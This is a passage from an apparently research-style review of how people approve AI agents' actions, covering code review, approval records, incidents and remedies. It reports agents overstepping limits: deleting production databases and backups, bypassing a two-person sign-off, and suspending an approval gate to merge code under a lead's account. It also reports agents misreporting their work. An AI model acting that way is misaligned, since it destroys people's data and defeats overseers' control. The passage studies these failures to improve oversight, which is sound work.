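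Rejections are a poor guide to how often reviewers catch wrong changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent-written pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Projects also reject pull requests because someone else has already solved the problem. In Qi and colleagues' data, 61% of the rejections had no stated reason.

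Qi and colleagues therefore ran some of the fixes themselves. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, 3 achieved a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected fixes that they managed to run, 6 achieved the claimed improvement.

If these samples were typical and projects merged 57% of all the fixes, they merged roughly 42% of the fixes that didn't work as claimed and roughly 75% of those that did. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, lower than in most of the approval experiments where it can be calculated.

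The samples may not have been typical, though. All the merged fixes had changed a test, and all the rejected ones had reported a measurement. The researchers tested the rejected fixes mostly on agent-built workloads. Some of the merges may also have had no human reviewer. A fix that fails to speed up a program may do no harm, so the 42% is better read as a rate of accepting false claims than of accepting dangerous code.

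In one example from the study, the coding agent Devin reported that it had cut a calculation in the Cal.com scheduling software from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for Devin's speed test, another approved the pull request, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported measuring the improvement again. The claim may well have been true, but the approval adds little evidence that it was.

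Wrong changes can do more damage when they affect security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used an automated scanner to check 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. The scanner flagged at least one new weakness in 104 of them (15.4%), including code that could let an attacker run commands on the computer. Projects merged 52.4% of the 675 requests, including many flawed ones, according to Rabbi and colleagues.

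A scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. More than a third of the warnings were about inefficient text-matching patterns, which are dangerous mainly when an attacker can choose the text. A reviewer could also reasonably accept a change that fixes a serious security flaw but introduces a trivial one. The 15.4% therefore indicates how often agents' security work deserves a closer look, but not how often reviewers were wrong to accept it.

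### Do reviewers apply the stricter standards they report?

Reviewers say they demand more of AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Among respondents, 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written requests. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Respondents also relied less on passing tests for AI-written changes, and 55.2% named their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approving them, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes.

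*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar preference. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed the automated tests. They were less willing when an AI had written the change, for all eight types of change. The difference was large for changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does, where 146 people rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher. The study treats these gaps as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI always came second, which invited people to contrast the two.

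*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent-written pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), there was no visible round of feedback and revision, and no reviewer had edited the code. The results differed greatly between agents. A person had given feedback or edited the code in 29 of 49 requests by GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

Codex's users were probably not that much more careless. A programmer can go through several drafts with an agent before opening a pull request, and the public record shows only the finished version. Looking only at merged requests also leaves out those that strict reviewers rejected. The people who answered the surveys may not have been the ones who merged these requests.

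The eye-tracking experiment avoids that last problem because it compared what the same people said and did. They spent more time on AI-labelled code, as they had said they would, but their eyes moved over it in the same way as over other code. This doesn't prove that reviewers miss more faults than they think, but the fact that most reviewers report higher standards doesn't necessarily mean that fewer wrong changes get through. A survey respondent can ask for more evidence without any extra work, while a reviewer has to wait for the evidence and then read it.

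### What an approval record proves

Studies of public projects rely on GitHub's records of who approved which changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how misleading these records can be. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a start-up whose software analyses confidential financial documents for lenders. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its security controls, and had to show how each change reached its product.

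Its rule allowed a change into the main version only after the change had passed the required tests and received an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding routine updates by a bot, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

| Account that approved | Account that opened the request | Merges |
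|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with the change marked as agent work | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with no such mark | 14 |

The agents broke no rule, because Manji had set them up to review colleagues' requests, check that the tests had passed and submit the approval. Sometimes an agent submitted Manji's decision, and sometimes it made the decision itself. Nobody noted the difference, and GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. The records therefore don't show how many of the 71 changes were correctly gated, which requires approval by the right reviewer. If one of the changes later caused damage, an investigator couldn't tell whether a person had wrongly approved it or an agent had decided alone.

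The other 192 approvals may not all reflect independent human reading either. One of the company's two engineers described using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checking whether the agents' findings were right. This can catch false alarms, but the engineer may miss any fault that the agents missed. An older experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), suggests that this risk is real. When the developers had an AI-drafted review of a program, they concentrated on the places it pointed to and found no more of the serious faults than they did without one.

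GitHub also records an approval as full when the reviewer attaches a condition to it. The same engineer approved two agent-written changes "with one precondition", which was that someone correct a wrong figure that would otherwise look valid. Both changes were merged without the correction. The engineer's judgement was sound, but a reviewer who wants something fixed first has to request changes instead of approving.

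An approval applies to one version of a change, but an agent can merge a later version before anyone reviews it. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next request, so six were merged with approvals of earlier versions and before the tests had run on the new ones. This didn't break the company's rule, which didn't cover the working copy where the agent was combining them. An engineer then approved the combined change, which altered 1,325 lines in 56 files, before it entered the main version. The record shows that the engineer approved the version that was merged, but not how much of it they read.

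The agents could also switch off the gate, because Manji's account could change its settings. In late September and early October, before the period when every merge met the rule, agents repeatedly suspended the approval requirement, merged a change and restored the requirement. Manji had recorded most of these as emergency changes. Anyone who checked only the current settings would have thought the gate had been in force throughout.

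Bashi AI is one small company, and Manji both managed the two engineers and wrote the study, so we can't use the 27% to estimate how common the practice is elsewhere. A GitHub approval shows only that an account approved a particular version at a particular time. The account's owner may not have made the decision, read the change or been satisfied with it, so any study that counts approvals as human decisions may be counting some that agents made.

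Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from listed people. Those people would have to keep their login details away from the agents, since an agent that can use a person's account can record an approval in that person's name. The record would then show who was responsible for an approval, but not whether the approval was right.

Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code under review. One of them ran a new test five times, and it failed three times even though it had passed the official check. An approval record would have looked the same if the engineer had never run the test.

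## What harm from approved AI actions has been recorded?

Nobody has published a count of the damage from AI actions that people approved. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems flagged, several collections of public reports, and a few accounts by people who lost data.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

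Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher (the level of deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, where a model reviews actions, the figure was 2.4%. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic graded only sessions that had already been flagged as suspicious, so serious harm is probably much rarer in ordinary use. The flagging could also distort the comparison between auto mode and manual approval. If the pipeline caught all the serious harm but flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag or how many sessions of each kind it graded.

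Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and anyone who already worked that way would have put their riskiest sessions in the manual group. Longer sessions could instead make auto mode look more harmful, because they give the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human judgement or against what users lost.

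A manually approved session can also include commands that nobody saw, because many users have standing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python script, so that its model can check those commands too. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rules rather than from people's answers to prompts. The 6.3% covers all serious unrequested harm in the flagged manual sessions, and an unknown share of that harm came from mistaken approvals.

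### Damage with the prompts off

The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them come from GitHub pages where users report software problems. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated damage.

Of the 105 reports linked to user review, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, so six must have involved both. In the 25 that involved only an uninformative prompt, a person could have approved something harmful, but not all of these reports describe damage.

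In one of the reports with an uninformative prompt, a forum post titled *Approval only showing start of command*, a Codex user noticed that approval prompts displayed only the first part of a command that joined two steps. To test this, the user had the agent request two harmless steps in one command. The user approved the step shown on the screen, and both ran. An automated reply from OpenAI's support service called this a known limitation. If the hidden step had deleted files, the loss would not have counted as a mistaken approval.

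Several of the best-known losses didn't involve an approval, so a more attentive reviewer would not have prevented them. The Replit agent deleted a production database, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases. A Cursor agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, using an access token meant for managing domain names that also gave it control of the database. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

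### Losses after a person agreed

The best-documented case in which someone agreed to the damaging action is the loss of the course platform at DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. On 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to set up a separate website. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

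Grigorev then copied the old state file across and didn't notice that the agent had unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's list now included the live course platform. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026), the agent next said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items another way. He thought this was logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted 2.5 years of students' work and the database's automated backups.

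Grigorev had therefore seen the command and a plausible reason for it, but nothing to suggest that it now covered the live database. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, so he didn't answer a permission prompt. He remembers thinking that the proposal made sense. The case falls between a mistaken approval and an action taken without an approval step, since he agreed to the command but the software didn't require him to.

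A permission prompt might not have saved the database, because Grigorev would have learned nothing new from seeing "terraform destroy". Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, which might have prevented the loss, but Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips the wait.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. In those 62, as in Grigorev's case, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. A reviewer who doesn't know about the hazard can easily miss it too.

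In the second case, also from February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. A folder with 15 years of family photos disappeared. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had mistaken the folder for an empty one and deleted it.

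The published accounts describe what the agent said it would delete, but not whether Davidov also saw the command, so it is unclear whether he approved the deletion by mistake. The agent may have deleted the photos at a different step from the one he approved.

The plainest case of rubber-stamping is among the 290 file-damage reports. A programmer lost configuration files because Claude repeatedly used "rm -rf", a command that deletes whole folders without asking again, and the programmer approved it each time without reading the prompt. The study's one-line summary doesn't cover whether the files were recoverable.

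### Why nobody can count the cases

Harm from approved actions looks very rare in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures. An agent built on generative AI took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those involved real harm. Only two of the 81 involved an agent that had to get confirmation for a consequential step.

This doesn't show that approval gates work well, because the registry doesn't record how many agents of each kind were in use or how many actions they took. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry's counts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or how well safeguards work. They also point out that people seldom report cases where a safeguard worked.

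Other catalogues don't separate approved actions from unapproved ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 incidents and found that reports rarely documented approval requirements consistently enough to classify incidents by them. So they sorted the incidents into low and high autonomy. The high-autonomy group includes both agents whose proposals a person approved and agents that a person only started or watched.

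Retellings can also obscure who decided what. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Davidov gave permission to delete temporary office files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which cites only NDTV's story, describes the agent as "being asked" to delete them. This turns an approval into a user request, so anyone counting approvals from the database would miss it.

The DataTalks.Club case has a similar problem. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, and the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) blames "overreliance and insufficient safeguards". Both explanations are reasonable, but neither mentions that the owner had agreed to the command.

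Incident records often contain errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 of them against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted two others. In one of these, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Many losses never become public. Someone who clicked "allow" may be too embarrassed to report it, and a company may not want its customers to know. Other victims don't know that anything happened. Among the cases in the file-damage study where it could be established whether users had noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved the theft of passwords or keys, which leaves the original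 files in place. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of damage that is easy to see.

Near misses could help, because they are probably more common than losses. The AI Incident Database accepts them, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the database contains only publicly reported incidents. A user who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to tell anyone. Companies can see more of these cases. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, which would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of processors. The agent nearly caused harm, but the case doesn't show whether an employee would have approved the command.

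Calculating how often approved actions cause harm requires knowing how many actions were approved. OpenAI has published that number for its own use of Codex, in what it calls an illustrative snapshot. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer was a model, which approved 713 and denied seven. Companies could publish the same figures for human reviewers, but they would still need to find out how many of the approved actions were wrong.

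### How much of the damage was undone

The file-damage study gives the best available figures on recovery, though they cover approved and unapproved actions together. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to reverse and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% could not be fully reversed, including 23% that were a total loss and 17% that were a partial loss.

For everyday mistakes, 40% is probably too high a value to use in the harm formula as the share of wrong actions that nobody undoes in time, because people who restore a file in a minute seldom report it publicly. The figures also include demonstrated attacks, some of which expose secrets, and that exposure can't be undone.

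Grigorev and Davidov recovered their data from copies they hadn't known about. Amazon's cloud service found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He had bought a support plan to get help quickly, which added about 10% to his bill. Davidov found nothing in the computer's trash, but Apple's support staff told him about an iCloud feature that could restore an earlier version.

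A record that marked these cases only as "recovered" would leave out some of the harm. Students couldn't use the course platform for a day, and Grigorev had to rebuild much of the infrastructure around the database.

### What an incident report would need to include

In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a forum post from July 2025 or later, a user of the Cursor coding tool describes losing a database to its agent for the second time. The post lists the version numbers of the editor and its components and reproduces the agent's long apologies. It never mentions whether a permission prompt appeared. To identify a mistaken approval, an investigator would need to know:

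- whether the agent stopped for approval, and which permission mode and standing rules were active
- who or what answered, how quickly, and after how many earlier prompts
- exactly what the screen displayed and exactly what ran
- what the user had asked for and what they had forbidden
- what the action destroyed or exposed, how much of it the user recovered, and at what cost

Software could save most of this automatically. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recommends recording consent as structured data, separate from the conversation. It discusses the researcher whose agent began deleting her real inbox, which she attributed to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. With a separate record of consent, an investigator could have identified each deletion as unapproved. But if the agent had deleted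 the messages through a shell command, the record would show only that the command was unapproved, not which messages it removed.

A consent record shows which actions lacked approval, but someone still has to compare an approved action with what the user wanted to find out whether the approval was a mistake, and that may mean asking the user.

Better incident reports would still leave out harm that nobody noticed. To estimate how often people approve wrong actions, companies would have to publish the number of prompts, approvals and refusals, then have someone recheck a random sample of the approvals. Hospital researchers review overridden drug alerts in a similar way.

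## What helps a reviewer catch a wrong action?

Telling reviewers to try harder is unlikely to be enough. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they missed hidden defects because they never produced the result that would have exposed the defects. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

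More promising remedies give the reviewer better evidence, change when the reviewer decides, or add a second reviewer. Others make wrong decisions easier to reverse.

### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence helps reviewers catch wrong actions. They used requests like the invoice case, in which an agent asks to send report.csv to an auditor. The file was built from raw invoice rows, but the user had allowed only summary totals.

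The simplest of the four approval screens showed a short description of the action. Another also showed the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient. A reviewer of the invoice request would see no reason to refuse it on either screen.

The other two screens contained enough information to expose the problem. One added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of every recorded step. One entry showed that the agent had selected raw rows, but the reviewer had to connect that entry with the file. The last screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, presented the same facts but made the connection for the reviewer. It put the restriction at the top and stated above the buttons, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It also highlighted the log entries behind that statement, but left the reviewer to judge whether sending the file broke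 the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, made 12 decisions each. Twenty people used each screen, and half the requests were wrong. The d′ column is calculated from the published counts.

| What the screen showed | Wrong requests approved | Sound requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
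| Exact inputs added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Adding facts accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop in mistaken approvals. The benefit of connecting those facts is less certain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced mistaken approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

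The connected screen didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the connected screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain and suggest a small diagram of where the file came from.

The better screens also take more of the reviewer's time. For the programmer who gets 200 prompts a day, one in 1,000 of them wrong, replacing the short description with the connected screen would add almost an hour of reading a day. The programmer would also refuse about 12 more sound requests a day, and would stop one more wrong action roughly every 16 working days. Stopping each extra wrong action would therefore take about 15 hours of reading and 190 needless refusals. That is not worthwhile if a typical mistake costs €400, but it is if the action could destroy a customer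 database.

The calculation assumes that people would behave as they did in the study, where half the requests were wrong. If mistakes were rarer, people might read less carefully, which would reduce both the burden and the benefit of the fuller screens. Either way, the fuller screens are better suited to a few dangerous actions than to every command.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

A display can make checking faster without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who supervised Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser and reports each step. In their first study, 12 people gave it tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts,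 the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

The researchers then designed a new display that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from both to the supporting evidence. They tested it with 12 other people, who each judged four finished answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

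People took an average of 271 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the old display and 230 with the new one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one.

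Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this false confidence. They prepared the checklist from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. In an earlier test of three designs, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in that test recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a checklist, although each design was tested on different tasks.

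In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the connected screen than with the log. But every fact on that screen was correct. Nobody has tested how often people would notice an error in its summary, and Hossain and colleagues consider that a necessary next study. A reviewer who trusts a false summary could do worse than one who has only the plain prompt.

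### Binding approval to the recorded action

One safeguard against false summaries is to have separate software, instead of the agent, report what the agent did. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the software records each tool call with its real inputs and effects. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the recorded origins of everything the agent read to produce it. If the agent produces report.csv from raw invoices, the file stays linked to them even if the agent renames it or describes it as a summary. The method is deliberately cautious and keeps the link to a source even when the agent copied nothing from it.

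The software also has to make sure the action on the screen is the one that runs. It can store the exact action, attach the approval to that stored version and refuse to run anything else. If the recipient changes after the user clicks "allow", the agent has to ask again. *Approve What, Exactly?* explains that European payment rules work in a similar way, since the code a customer enters to confirm a payment is valid only for the amount and payee they saw.

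Binding ensures that the reviewer's decision applies to the right action, but *Approve What, Exactly?* acknowledges that a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. The paper tested displays built from the recorded action, using language models as reviewers. The models caught 98% of attacks with such a display and 30% without it, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. These results aren't evidence about people. The closest human evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose reviewers made fewer mistaken approvals when they saw an action's exact inputs.

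The loss at DataTalks.Club shows why the display needs to include an action's effects. Alexey Grigorev needed to see the list of what "terraform destroy" would delete. Binding his approval to the command would only have guaranteed that exactly this command ran.

Such a display is only as complete as the records behind it. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of the records, their monitor detected 64% of violations that build up over several steps, down from 86%. They recommend marking gaps in the evidence so that a reviewer doesn't mistake missing information for a clean history.

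### Approving plans in place of single steps

A plan shows the reviewer how the steps fit together and lets them make one decision about a whole piece of work. In Anthropic's figures, users refused 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, though this gap doesn't prove that they examine plans more closely.

People could refuse 39% of plans and only 3% of prompts even if they judged both equally well. A reviewer who always refuses 60% of unsuitable proposals and 2% of suitable ones would refuse 3% of prompts if just under 2% of them were unsuitable, and 39% of plans if 64% of those were. Plans probably do need changes more often than single commands, because they have more parts and users may object to any of them. Refusing plans at random could also produce the 39% figure, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of the refused plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved.

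Plan approval also comes too early to catch some mistakes. In the invoice case, the plan to read the invoices, calculate the totals and send them to the auditor could have been sound. The agent departed from it only after reading hidden instructions in a vendor's note. Even without an attack, an agent makes choices that nobody could have anticipated in the plan. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, so the agent had to choose one, and participants disagreed about which was right.

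Approving a plan is therefore most useful for catching a misunderstanding before work begins. A user who sees "delete all orders placed before 2019" in a plan can correct it then. To catch later departures from the plan, the software would have to compare each step with the approved version and ask for approval again when they differ. The plan has to be specific for this to work, because a step such as "clean up the database" would cover almost anything.

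### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

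Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% across the other three designs. The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. But people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so those three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

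The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy in picking the ingredient (57%, compared with 56%). Going by the figures, people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). They also found the system more complex. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice with the designs they liked least, which is a problem for any company that wants users to keep the feature on.

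Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested giving people only part of an explanation so they would have to work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 and 210 people, participants were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. In both tasks, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts, people could check a full explanation themselves.

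*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test most relevant to agents. In the test, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. Before giving their verdict, some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to answer questions about what would happen if a step changed, and others had to answer both kinds. The rest answered no questions.

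People who examined the assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that considered changed steps, not against people who answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result reversed. The odds of a correct verdict were less than half as high for people who examined the assumptions as for people who answered no questions. The paper still recommends the assumption questions, but these contradictory results are weak support for them. Participants thought the questions about changed steps were more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed work.

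People don't always stick to an answer they have committed to, either. In Chanda and colleagues' study, some doctors gave up right answers.

At an approval gate, people can decide what the agent may do before they see the command it proposes. The shop's employee could specify which orders are safe to delete, and the screen could then show that answer beside the agent's command. A mandatory wait is easier to build, but 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would add 100 minutes to the programmer's day, and many people would probably spend the wait doing something else.

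### Planted tests

Some airport X-ray systems insert an image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener it was a test. A company could do the same with permission prompts by occasionally showing a dangerous command that can't run. The vendor in Anthropic's experiment used this method, replacing the text of one prompt in each session.

Planted tests would let a company measure its own reviewers. If the programmer sees about 50 wrong requests a year and nobody knows which ones they are, the company can't calculate an unsafe approval rate. Four tests a day would give it about 1,000 known cases a year. At 16 seconds each, they would take the programmer about a minute a day. The company would also need to check a sample of refused requests, because a reviewer could pass every test by refusing anything unfamiliar.

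Tests might also improve performance by making requests that deserve refusal more common. Four tests a day would raise their share from 0.1% to about 2%. Research on visual search suggests that reviewers would then refuse more readily, catching more dangerous commands but also blocking more of the safe ones. It doesn't suggest that they would get better at telling the two apart. The benefit could also be brief, as it was when participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study became more cautious after a visible failure.

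Hospitals use planted mistakes too. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff entered a simulated patient room with eight deliberate errors and hazards. They typically caught or avoided six, but only 55% noticed that a drug had the wrong strength or form. They completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. A hospital can use results like these to find where its training is failing, but they don't prove that repeated testing would make staff safer at work.

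If every planted test command wipes a whole disk, reviewers may pass the tests and still approve sending report.csv to the auditor. Tests that always look alike could also teach reviewers to recognise tests rather than dangerous actions. No trial has yet shown whether planted tests reduce mistaken approvals of agents' actions.

### A second reviewer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, so researchers have studied second reviewers for decades. In a children's hospital, observers recorded errors as 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses (Westbrook, 2021). Most double checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Errors were no less frequent or severe in doses with a primed check than in doses that one nurse checked alone. Each double check took about 6.4 minutes.

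*Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, from PCHSS, the Australian research centre behind the study, reports that only about 1% of the 3,563 doses that required a double check received an independent one. The study is therefore much better evidence of what nurses do in practice than of what two independent reviewers could achieve.

Other hospital evidence is also discouraging. A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, a difference of less than one error per 1,000 doses. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 relevant studies, and their quality varied widely. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites that review as evidence that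 double-checking, as nurses practise it, doesn't effectively reduce errors.

One evaluation looked at what happened when double checks stopped being compulsory for high-risk medicines. It covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or deaths, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*. If the old checks were mostly primed, dropping them may have removed little protection.

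In simulations, adding a second reviewer helps catch errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses caught more medication errors than one, but still missed many. In a more recent randomised simulation with 82 nurses, pairs checking independently caught 78% of planted errors, compared with 66% for nurses working alone. The pairs missed 22%, whereas they would have missed only about 11% if the two nurses' errors had been unrelated.

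That improvement also depended on experience. Experienced nurses caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs, while nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs. One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Less experienced nurses found fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone. Independent double checks added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

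These results suggest that when an agent's action gets a second review, both reviewers should start from the user's instructions and the recorded action, and each should give a verdict before seeing the other's. Code reviewers often start from an earlier verdict instead. An engineer who reads an agent's review and then confirms its findings has been primed by that review, and a manager who approves because a colleague already has is primed in the same way.

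Even a well-designed double check can fail if people skip or shorten it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses do this, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. Programmers have similar reasons to hurry, so a company is more likely to get two careful reviews if it asks for them only before the most dangerous actions.

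### Delay and undo

The remaining remedies work after the reviewer has clicked "allow". Software can delay an approved action or run it in a reversible form. For example, the shop's software could hide the old orders for 30 days before erasing them.

Undoing wrong actions could reduce harm substantially without improving anyone's judgement. If the programmer's team reversed 90% of wrong actions in time instead of 75%, the share that did lasting damage would fall from 25% to 10%, cutting expected harm by 60%. That is slightly more than the 56% cut from replacing Hossain and colleagues' plain prompt with their connected screen. This is only arithmetic, because nobody has measured how much undo features reduce the harm from approved agent actions.

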